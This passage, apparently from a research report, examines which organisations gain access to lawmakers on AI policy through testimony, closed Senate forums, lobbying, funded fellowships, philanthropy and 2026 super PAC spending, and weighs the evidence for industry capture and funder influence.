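Counts of newspaper articles suggest a limit on how much warnings of catastrophe could have displaced coverage of other harms. If every article that mentioned existential risks in the 27-country study had replaced one about other harms, the loss would be about one article in fourteen, or one in ten if the model missed as many such articles as it might have. But this estimate counts a passing mention the same as a front-page story. It also averages over nearly three years, and existential risks may have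 taken up a far larger share of coverage in the weeks after the 2023 statement.

Governments can focus more heavily on catastrophic risks than newspapers do. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, three of the four roundtables on risks were about subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with harms such as bias and misinformation. The summit probably would not have taken place without warnings of catastrophe, so its focus on extinction may not have drawn attention away from other harms.

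A better test for the press would adapt King and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could arrange for outlets to publish articles about extinction on random dates, then count how many stories the same outlets ran on present harms over the following month. They can't randomise a parliament's business, but they could study committees that hold a fixed number of hearings each year, where a new subject has to replace an old one. The critics would be right about those committees if hearings on extinction replaced hearings on police algorithms, but not if they replaced hearings on subjects unrelated to AI, such as rural broadband.

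## Which organisations reach lawmakers and officials directly?

Where researchers have counted contacts with lawmakers and officials on AI, companies are usually the largest group, but their lead is much smaller at public hearings than in lobbying. Most direct access depends on someone in government choosing whom to hear from, as when a committee decides whom to invite to a fixed number of hearings. Organisations can partly get around this by paying for lobbyists who keep asking for meetings, or for staff who work inside an official's office.

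### Committee testimony

In the US Congress, the committee chair decides who testifies. Other members of the majority party can suggest names, and since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. Federal officials made up a quarter of the witnesses. Companies, trade associations and farm groups made up 17%, think tanks and universities together 8%, and labour unions 2%. Business supplied about a third of the witnesses from outside government.

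The mix of witnesses depends partly on why the chair called the hearing. House committees invited more federal officials, researchers and companies when they were exploring a subject without a bill. Once they had a bill, they turned more to unions, trade associations and membership groups, which could tell them who would support or oppose it. Ban and colleagues think this is because chairs are free to learn about a subject until they back a bill, after which they need to win support for it.

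Exploratory hearings matter most for agenda-setting because they take place while a committee is still working out what the problem is. Companies and think tanks are more likely than unions to testify at them. Unions tend to testify later, when members are already debating the clauses of a bill. This pattern is an average across six decades and all subjects, however, and a chair who worries about AI and jobs can invite unions earlier.

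Elections also change who testifies. When the president's party did not control the House, committees invited fewer federal officials and more researchers. Researchers' share of witnesses rose by two percentage points, or about a fifth of its usual level. A think tank may therefore get more invitations to testify about AI because of an election result, even if AI played no part in the election.

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The witnesses listed in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) were more mixed than the paper's statement that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" suggests. Of the 21 people who testified, Leach places eight in the technology industry and two more, the researchers Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, in both industry and academia.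 Three of the eight ran small companies that make or detect deepfakes, and had little in common with OpenAI. Another three witnesses represented publishers and broadcasters, who were in dispute with AI companies over the use of their work.

Even so, at least 11 of the 20 witnesses from outside government came from some kind of business, well above the usual one-third share. None of the 21 witnesses in total came from a civil-rights group or a trade union.

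Leach argues that senators also adopted the companies' way of talking about AI. She finds three recurring ideas in the hearings: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are defending American values. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but admitted that current systems couldn't. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that caveat. Some of Leach's other examples are less convincing. For instance, she compares Senator Cory Booker's remark that the AI genie was already out of the bottle with the same remark by an executive at the chipmaker Nvidia, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Booker may have picked up the metaphor from companies elsewhere, or he may have already known it because it is a cliché.

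*Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, quotes Blumenthal telling a panel in September 2023, "I can go down our framework and tie the proposals to specific comments" by Altman and others. Legislators rarely link a proposed law to testimony so directly. However, Blumenthal had reason to be generous as a chair thanking his guests, and the witnesses were addressing a problem he had already decided to examine. His remark therefore fits Kingdon's view that specialists mainly affect which policy options a government considers.

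### The Senate's closed forums

In June 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer said committee hearings were not enough for a subject like AI. He and three other senators, two of them Republicans, hosted nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. The hosts controlled the guest list, and the rule that lets a minority party call witnesses did not apply.

Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* described the guests at the Senate's first AI Insight Forum as mainly industry officials, with "a sliver of civil society groups". Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that companies could lobby Congress there with nobody to push back. A few guests could have pushed back, including two mentioned in the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler and Deborah Raji, an expert on auditing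 algorithms. But some senators complained that they could not speak or ask questions.

Later forums were more mixed. In *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, Miller (2023) counted 108 attendees at the first six forums, including 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. "Civil society" covers conservative think tanks such as the Heritage Foundation as well as unions and civil-rights groups, so its members often disagreed. Thirteen of the 127 people at the first seven forums, or about 10%, came from unions, which have made up 2% of congressional witnesses over the long run. However, Schumer had made the workforce one of his topics, so he would naturally have invited unions.

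These totals combine forums that differed greatly. Miller judged the ninth, on national security, perhaps the least balanced. Its 21 guests included executives from Microsoft and the defence companies Palantir and Anduril, but representatives of only two civil-liberties groups and one union. Schumer mentioned China or the Chinese eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words, then put his first questions to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Most of the technology companies asked for more government funding for AI, and participants spent little time on the dangers of military AI.

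A separate forum on the same day covered catastrophic risks. Schumer asked each of the 17 participants to state, in thirty seconds or less, the probability that advanced AI would lead to doom. Seven came from companies or investment firms. Only one, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came from a safety-focused institute, but Bengio and Stuart Russell, both from universities, share many of its concerns. Russell told Miller that the people who put the probability at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the answer, and that he was a little surprised the senators had invited them. Another guest, Okezue Bell of the technology group Fidutam, said that many speakers wanted to tackle near-term harms partly to prevent long-term ones.

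Senator Chuck Schumer's office published participants' statements from this forum, so the public can read what some of the guests argued. It is harder to tell whether the discussion changed anything. Besides the hosts, only two senators attended any part of it. Before the series began, Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) predicted that the substantive work would happen at committee level, among key lawmakers' staff. After the final forum, Mike Rounds, one of the hosts, said it was time for the committees to step in.

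The forums also came too late to put catastrophic risks on Schumer's agenda. He had already included "guarding against doomsday scenarios" in the list of topics he announced in June, so anyone who persuaded him to include it must have done so before then.

### Private briefings

Schumer talked with at least 100 developers, executives, scientists and advocates before he announced his plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation*. Small organisations can get conversations like these more easily than a place at a hearing, where they have to compete for three or four seats. To brief someone, they need only one official or staff member who will listen.

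ControlAI, a British campaign group that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, relies heavily on meetings with lawmakers. Its staff brief members of Parliament and ask them to support a public call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. By the end of 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported it. A group without a famous name or a large company behind it can therefore reach a national legislature, though the number of supporters doesn't indicate how many were already worried when they agreed to meet, or how much time they have since spent on the subject.

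A briefing can also circulate widely without the public knowing. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, emailed several members of a network of policy groups a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported the email. A RAND spokesperson confirmed it and said Alstott had wanted discretion because the document was not final. A count of hearings and citations would not have included this proposal.

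Alstott later testified in public too, telling a Senate panel in September about existential risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". This is better evidence than most that testimony affected a politician's attention, but it comes from one senator speaking about several witnesses.

Social norms and personal connections help companies get private meetings. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed a policy expert who said elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. Another interviewee thought one executive at a major AI company had more of a voice in policy debates partly because the executive was so sociable and well connected. Charities may struggle to get the same social access, even if they learn to write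 good briefings.

### Lobbying

American law requires organisations that employ lobbyists to register them and report what they lobby on. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues and based on work by Cheng and Tanglis, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington grew by 120% in 2023, and industry organisations had hired 85% of these lobbyists.

In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by high-level members of the European Commission were with industry, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Wei and colleagues got this figure from an interviewee.

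| Who had access | Period | Share from business | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional witnesses from outside government, on all subjects | 1960–2018 | about 32% | Ban and colleagues |
| Guests at the first six Insight Forums | 2023 | 41% | Miller |
| Witnesses from outside government at six Senate hearings on AI | 2023–24 | at least 55% | Leach |
| High-level European Commission meetings on AI | 2023 | 77% | Wei and colleagues |
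| Lobbyists working on AI in Washington | 2023 | 85% | Wei and colleagues |

The rows count different things, so the exact gaps between them mean little. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once counts the same as one who worked on nothing else, and a meeting with ten companies may count the same as a meeting with one. But the order of the rows makes sense. Senators who draw up a guest list know people will criticise it, so they have reason to include some unions and civil-rights groups. Nobody balances the list of people who ask for meetings, so it mostly reflects who can afford to keep asking.

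These figures also don't show what the lobbyists wanted. Wei and colleagues found that companies had different and sometimes opposing aims, and that many that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. An AI developer warning a minister about bioweapons and a software company asking for weaker rules on hiring tools would both count as industry contacts, but they would draw attention to different risks.

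By 2026 AI companies were trying to help elect sympathetic legislators as well as persuade those already in office. Semafor's *Debatable* feature describes technology executives as fixtures on Capitol Hill and reports that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were moving into political spending to influence AI rules (Chalfant, 2026). That April, Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC, backed five House Democrats in a single week. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

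### Advisory bodies

An advisory body gives outsiders a regular place in government discussions, and the minister or agency that sets it up chooses its members. When the US Department of Homeland Security created an AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024, 13 of the 22 members were company chief executives, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Leaders of civil-rights groups also had seats. The members lost this access in January 2025, when the department ended its advisory appointments after the presidency changed hands.

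Committees that write technical standards are more open to anyone with the time to attend. This tends to favour companies, which can afford to send engineers to years of meetings. Wei and colleagues warn that too many industry members on standards committees or advisory councils could help companies capture policy. Standards committees affect which risks a developer has to measure once a law refers to their standards, but they rarely decide whether a government notices a risk.

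### Fellows in government offices

Organisations can also pay for people to work inside the government. A 1970 law lets non-profit organisations cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies, many of which lack staff who understand technology.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has long worked on catastrophic risks from AI and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funded the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created in 2022, and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

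The fellows worked in offices that mattered for AI policy. Schumer's three co-hosts at the Insight Forums each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal's office had one who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, and on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would help draft legislation and educate members of Congress.

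Critics made two complaints. First, Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that the fellows and the think tanks that Open Philanthropy also funded would lead Congress to neglect bias, misinformation and other present harms. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress would lose interest in AI after one attempt at legislation, so a bill on the wrong risks would use up the only chance.

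The other complaint was about conflicts of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. Raji added that a licensing law, which several experts funded by Open Philanthropy supported, would favour the few companies able to meet its requirements.

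Those involved rejected most of this:

- Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, said that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices.
- Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He denied that money motivated its work, and said that its 2017 payment to OpenAI was a grant for safety work. He also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller companies.
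- Moskovitz said that any returns from his Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy.
- RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which both received Open Philanthropy money, said that funders did not control their research or recommendations. RAND added that people can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time.
- The Center for a New American Security, another recipient, said that it took no institutional positions on policy and accepted money from a broad range of sources for purposes that fitted its mission.
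- Senate offices said that the senators made their own decisions. Todd Young's office said that its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide at the Commerce Committee said that its fellow had mostly worked on a law about computer chips. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on his licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply.

An Open Philanthropy page from August 2022 complicates Zwetsloot's answer. Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon's later page on the fellowship did not include this language.

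Politico's investigation is good evidence that people with Open Philanthropy funding had unusually close access to legislators, but weaker evidence that they changed what those legislators cared about. Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed licences for advanced AI, but Altman had also urged Congress to require them. An office that already cared about catastrophic risks may also have been more likely to want a fellow who understood them, as Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict. To separate these explanations, a researcher could compare the later AI bills and hearings of offices that took a fellow with those of offices that wanted one but didn't get one.

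People who worry about catastrophe are not the only ones who use this method. Zwetsloot and Levine pointed to other groups that place technology fellows in Congress, and Wei and colleagues cite a later Politico story about congressional staff whose salaries came from technology companies, including Google and Microsoft. Fellows can do more for an organisation's concerns than most witnesses because they are still working in the office when a bill has to be written.

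### Have companies captured AI policy?

Wei and colleagues count access to lawmakers and officials as regulatory capture only if the industry's influence leads to policy that works against the public interest. A good law that companies wanted doesn't count.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from government, academia and civil society, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. When describing how industry exerts influence, the experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 of the interviews. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine. Wei and colleagues use "agenda-setting" broadly, to include framing and promoting default standards as well as steering attention towards some problems and away from others.

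One AI ethics researcher said that the heavy focus on tools that generate text and images allows police, military and surveillance uses to be ignored. The researcher added that when companies' models are used in these ways, the companies claim the problem has nothing to do with them. Other interviewees described companies warning that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, or drawing officials into technical arguments that only engineers could win. A civil-rights group that wants to discuss who should have power over AI may find that the meeting is about error rates instead.

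The count of 15 is weaker evidence than it seems because the interviewer showed people a table of possible mechanisms, including agenda-setting, before asking which mattered most. Wei and colleagues also didn't approach anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The project took place at RAND, which itself competes for officials' attention. The interviews show that people close to AI policy widely believe that companies influence its agenda, but they don't measure how much.

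Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured. They mainly feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which was Raji's worry about licensing, and two of them doubted it was happening.

### Can governments regulate AI without depending on companies?

Wei and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the danger of capture, though they call these ideas preliminary. Governments could publish more about lobbyists' meetings, enforce stricter rules on officials who leave for industry, and consult other groups before anyone drafts a bill. They could fund academics and auditors to make them less dependent on company money, and require companies to report on their systems. Above all, they could hire and train more specialists of their own. Most of the interviewees doubted that transparency would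 be enough by itself, and wider consultation could slow policy on a technology that changes quickly.

One objection is that governments need knowledge that only companies have. Nathan Leamer, whose group Build American AI is affiliated with Leading the Future, told Semafor that it is "a dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at a distance. He argued that rules written that way would be obsolete almost immediately, but accepted that academics, government experts and voters should also take part.

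Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, replied in the same exchange that nobody wants officials to ignore companies. He thinks governments should collect as much information from companies as possible, but companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author".

Hauser's distinction works well for facts that a government knows it needs. The government can require a developer to hand over test results or report accidents without letting the developer draft the law in return. But Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security pointed out that governments are so far behind that they "often don't know what questions to ask". A reporting duty is of little use to officials who can't tell which tests matter or what a company has left out.

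This makes in-house expertise the most important remedy, since the others partly depend on it. Publishing a list of meetings tells the public who had access, but it doesn't help officials judge what they heard. More seats for civil-rights groups would bring in knowledge of how AI affects people, but not of how an unreleased model behaves. Britain's AI Security Institute can test some models, which gives ministers a source besides the companies' own claims. But it needs companies to give it the models, and many of the specialists such bodies want to hire have worked for AI companies or could later earn far more there.

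Congress had more expertise of its own until 1995, when Republican leaders in the House cut off funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised committees on new technologies. Ban and colleagues found that in the two House committees that had used the office most, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities then fell by at least 24% relative to other committees. The office's staff had helped committees to find experts and to judge between them.

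That estimate rests on only two committees, and the House cut committee staff in the same year. But it suggests that a government with its own AI specialists would hear from more outside researchers. Lesser-known researchers might gain the most, because an overworked aide who knows little about AI is unlikely to find them.

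## How does funding decide which organisations are heard?

Funders influence who gets heard on AI mainly by deciding which organisations can afford to exist, hire staff and campaign. It is much harder to show that money changes what an organisation says about AI risks, because a funder can choose a group that already shares its concerns.

### From a grant to a meeting

Grantmaking usually begins when a funder chooses a problem. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes what happens next at foundations that worry about catastrophic risks. The largest of these foundations, Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. 80,000 Hours wrote the article to attract people to grantmaking, so it has reason to stress how much grants achieve.

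Besides reading proposals, grantmakers look for gaps and for people to fill them. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker, noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety. He suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which had concentrated on research, start a fellowship to teach practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and it decided to go ahead because of his advice and a grant.

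Grants pay for salaries, and funders sometimes help with publicity. One grantmaker arranged media training for a researcher whose work was attracting journalists. Funders also consider how politicians will react to an applicant. The article quotes a comment its author often heard, "I don't think this person would come across well on Capitol Hill." If funders reject a group for this reason, it may never get the chance to show that politicians would listen to it.

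Any coverage and meetings that follow will strengthen the organisation's next grant application. According to 80,000 Hours, news stories about alarming developments in AI will probably quote someone whose work depends on grants. 80,000 Hours gives no figures, but the claim fits Stecuła and Thrall's finding that human-rights organisations with small budgets got little coverage. A researcher may also become well known first and attract funders afterwards.

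### Where the money comes from

The best figures are for philanthropy concerned with catastrophic risks. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists these as the five largest funders:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
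| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

With the smaller funders included, the total is roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Some money is counted twice because these funders also give to each other, and many of the figures are guesses. The 2026 estimate for Longview, for example, is double what it moved in the first half of the year. Even so, the totals are far more than the roughly $9 million that 80,000 Hours estimates was donated to AI safety in 2017.

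Much of this money pays for technical research and training rather than policy work. Some of it is also tied to the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its grants depend on the success of a company that many of its grantees may want governments to regulate.

Philanthropic funding for rights and labour is harder to add up. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a programme to spend $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what the safety funders gave in 2025. The full amount for rights and labour is probably higher, since civil-rights groups can use general donations for work on AI, and unions get most of their money from members' dues.

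A smaller budget doesn't necessarily mean less influence. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff argue that close ties to major donors helped the movement against extreme AI risks grow. But they describe the AI ethics movement, which stresses bias and discrimination, as unusually successful in getting policy attention. Most government documents on AI strategy have long sections on ethics. However, these sections are easy to include and don't show how much officials did about the problems.

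Companies can pay for policy teams and lobbyists out of their revenue or investors' money, without having to convince a foundation to fund them. They and their investors also give to political committees. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counts $60 million in corporate political contributions from large technology and AI companies through March 2026. Of this, $50 million went to Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC.

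### The Washington think tanks of 2023

*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, October 2023) reported on three new organisations. It linked most of the new groups to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made preventing an AI catastrophe one of its priorities.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its funding from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to study AI governance. The entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend said he was the sole funder of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Anonymous donors from technology and finance paid to start the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute.

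The last of these shows how quickly a new organisation can gain access. It launched in August and by October said it had met two dozen lawmakers. Axios, Vox and many other outlets had used its research and opinion polls. Polls help an unknown group get into the news because they give reporters a new number to write about. But 2023 was an unusually easy year to start, since ChatGPT had made AI one of the most popular subjects in Congress. The same money might have bought much less attention two years earlier.

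Matsakis thought that the groups belonged to one ideological tradition despite their differences, and that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside it. Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard, so he didn't need a grant to interest him in the movement's concerns. Open Philanthropy's funding came later and helped ARI, which already existed, to grow. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* quotes a report that ARI had received large grants from Open Philanthropy for both its charitable work and its advocacy.

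### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for strong laws against catastrophic risks, including licences for advanced AI. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations and warned that the center would have to shut down within 30 days. The center says it stopped most of its operations that June and laid off most of its staff. It would need about $150,000 a month to restart.

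One organisation's staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, but that access alone did not bring in its next grant. The organisation's staff argued that funders favour research over advocacy. They estimated that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, and that major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. One former employee estimated that direct advocacy received around $20 million a year, or 2.5% of AI safety funding, but thought the share could be from 1% to 15%.

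BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy* came to a similar conclusion after interviews with about 30 people, mainly in the UK. Some of them worked for campaigning organisations, which would benefit if funders agreed.

American tax law accounts for part of the imbalance. Donors can deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income, but not gifts to the type of non-profit that can lobby without limit. Many foundations can't fund that type at all. A funder could therefore value advocacy highly and still give most of its money to research.

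The former employee also admitted that the Center had made serious mistakes. It lacked technical expertise, hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them. Its staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. After talking to people who knew the funders, the employee became convinced that these problems had mattered more than the staff first thought. Green-Lowe said instead that a co-founder had lost interest for mostly private reasons and that funders had read far too much into it.

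No large funder seems to have publicly explained why it turned the Center down. Green-Lowe said several conversations with donors left him confused. Before the closure, Open Philanthropy had written in general terms that it rejects most of the opportunities it sees, for many different reasons, and that outsiders usually guess those reasons wrongly. Funders have reason to be cautious about advocacy. 80,000 Hours says some grantmakers regret past grants, and it cites advocacy that provoked a political backlash as an example of a harmful grant.

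Funders gave grants to ARI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had also supported the Center itself, which suggests that funders did not simply dislike advocacy. The facts better fit a narrower complaint, that few advocacy groups could meet the funders' standards and the Center wasn't one of them. The funders' choices still affected what Congress heard, because ARI works on present harms as well as catastrophic risks, while the Center had talked openly about catastrophe when other groups chose gentler language.

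### Paying for journalists

Funders can also pay for reporting on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places fellows in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, the *Guardian* and NBC News and pays their salaries. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Tarbell names Open Philanthropy as its largest donor. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million.

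The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, argues that these donors are buying coverage of their own concerns. It reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common subjects. One fellow at NBC wrote about claims that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the Future of Life Institute. NBC disclosed that the institute helps fund Tarbell.

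Tarbell says neither it nor its donors control what fellows write. It selects fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", and its executive director, Cillian Crosson, says fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. The host newsroom also fact-checks fellows' articles the same way it checks others.

The review is weak evidence of a tilt in the fellows' coverage. Most of the articles it describes are about deepfakes, self-harm, cheating, bigotry in AI models and other subjects that would interest any AI reporter. Only one subject, models that mislead users while pursuing their own goals, is close to loss of control. The Washington Examiner also did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, or with their own work before the fellowship.

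But even if nobody interferes with the reporting, a newsroom that gets a free AI reporter will probably publish more about AI, and Tarbell's safeguards can't prevent that. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. Donors who care about dangerous housing or water pollution could pay for reporters too, but if they don't, those subjects may get less coverage.

### Leading the Future and Public First Action

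In the 2026 congressional elections, two rival networks spent heavily on AI policy. Leading the Future wants one national framework that would override stricter state laws. Public First Action wants stronger oversight of AI and opposes blocking state laws unless there are adequate federal safeguards. Each network has a super PAC for Democratic candidates, another for Republican ones, and a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. Meta backs a separate group of super PACs, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

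| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Total the network says it has raised | over $140 million (April 2026) | over $80 million (June 2026) |
| Independent expenditures in filings | $37.3 million (late November) | $26.4 million (1 December) |

Independent expenditures pay for advertisements and other campaigning for or against a candidate, without the candidate's involvement. The figure for Leading the Future comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which collects federal filings. The figure for Public First combines $18.5 million from its Democratic arm (Transformer, *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, 2026) and $7.9 million from its Republican arm (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026).

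The networks announce totals much larger than outsiders can check. NOTUS, a news outlet, reported Leading the Future's claim that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The network's main committee declared $50.3 million in its filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC, 2026). Both figures may be right, because the larger one includes a non-profit whose finances the filing doesn't cover.

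By the end of March 2026, Leading the Future's main committee had declared raising $75.5 million, of which $75 million came from four people: the venture capitalists Andreessen and Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

The money behind Public First is harder to trace, because its Democratic and Republican super PACs got nearly all their funds from other parts of the network. In June, the network announced that it had raised $80 million. Anthropic had given $20 million by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In September, The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reported that Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* called this half of the $80 million raised, but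 if Anthropic's second $20 million came on top of the June total, its share is closer to 40%.

*I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post by a private individual, says that Anthropic's first $20 million could legally pay only for education and public awareness. But such a donation can free other donors' money for elections.

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York. He had written the state's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish their safety protocols and disclose breaches. The network spent $8.2 million against him, which would have funded the Center for AI Policy for four and a half years at its restart cost. Public First's Democratic arm supported Bores, but he lost the primary.

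Nobody can be sure that the money defeated him. In March each side had shown reporters a poll suggesting that its own spending was working, and Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* found the results starkly different. Leading the Future's overall record is also weak evidence that its spending works. Of the 28 candidates it backed, 25 had won their primaries when CNBC counted, but it often chose people who were likely to win anyway. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* notes that President Trump had already endorsed two of the candidates.

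Together, the two sides accounted for only about 2% of the $3.1 billion that independent groups had spent on congressional races by 24 October, according to figures in UA.News' *Independent groups spend $3.1B on US congressional elections* (2026).

The spending could affect the policy agenda even without changing any election results. Colin McGlynn of the campaign group Demand Progress Action told The New Republic that Leading the Future had begun by trying to "scare people into line". A candidate who saw what happened to Bores might decide to say nothing about AI. This would be a nondecision of the kind Bachrach and Baratz described.

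McGlynn thought the tactic had weakened by September because voters were angry about data centres, and said the network had basically stopped spending. The network then spent more, and its total rose from $24.7 million in July, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, to $37.3 million by late November, partly through a new committee for candidates who support data centres.

### Will new money go to the same few groups?

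Employees of the leading AI companies may soon have far more money to donate. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37–100 billion a year across all causes once the two companies sell shares to the public. In *The Flood*, Leicht worries that most of the money that goes to politics will go to a handful of safety groups with similar tactics.

He argues that only a few organisations are ready to use such money, because doing so requires experienced political staff, a reputable super PAC and contacts in Congress. The largest groups gain influence and a track record, which help them raise more money. Donors who care about safety but dislike these groups' tactics would have to support them anyway or give nothing.

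Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have applied rules like those in the most ambitious state laws nationwide and strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and ARI ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht says the advertisements linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings and ignored the bill's safety benefits.

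In his view, these groups are betting that they can get a better deal later. They also depend on a broad alliance, including unions and child-safety groups, that would not give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on AI safety. He considers this reasonable for any one organisation but dangerous for a whole movement. A politician who wants to try a different compromise may expect people who share her concern about catastrophe to attack her.

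Leicht admits he liked the draft and accepts that it probably wouldn't have passed anyway. His prediction is about money that mostly hasn't arrived yet, but early donations are consistent with it. In Public First's own super PAC, which Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) covers separately, named Anthropic employees had given nearly two-thirds of the $4.9 million raised by the end of September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million.

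A shortage of grantmakers could concentrate funding further. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, according to a director quoted by 80,000 Hours. Someone with that much to give and little time may find it easier to enlarge a familiar organisation than to investigate ten new ones. However, Coefficient's share of AI safety giving is expected to fall from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026, according to the funder bulletin. Coefficient Giving also wants more funders, partly to support groups that its largest donor is not well placed to back.

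### Does money change what organisations say?

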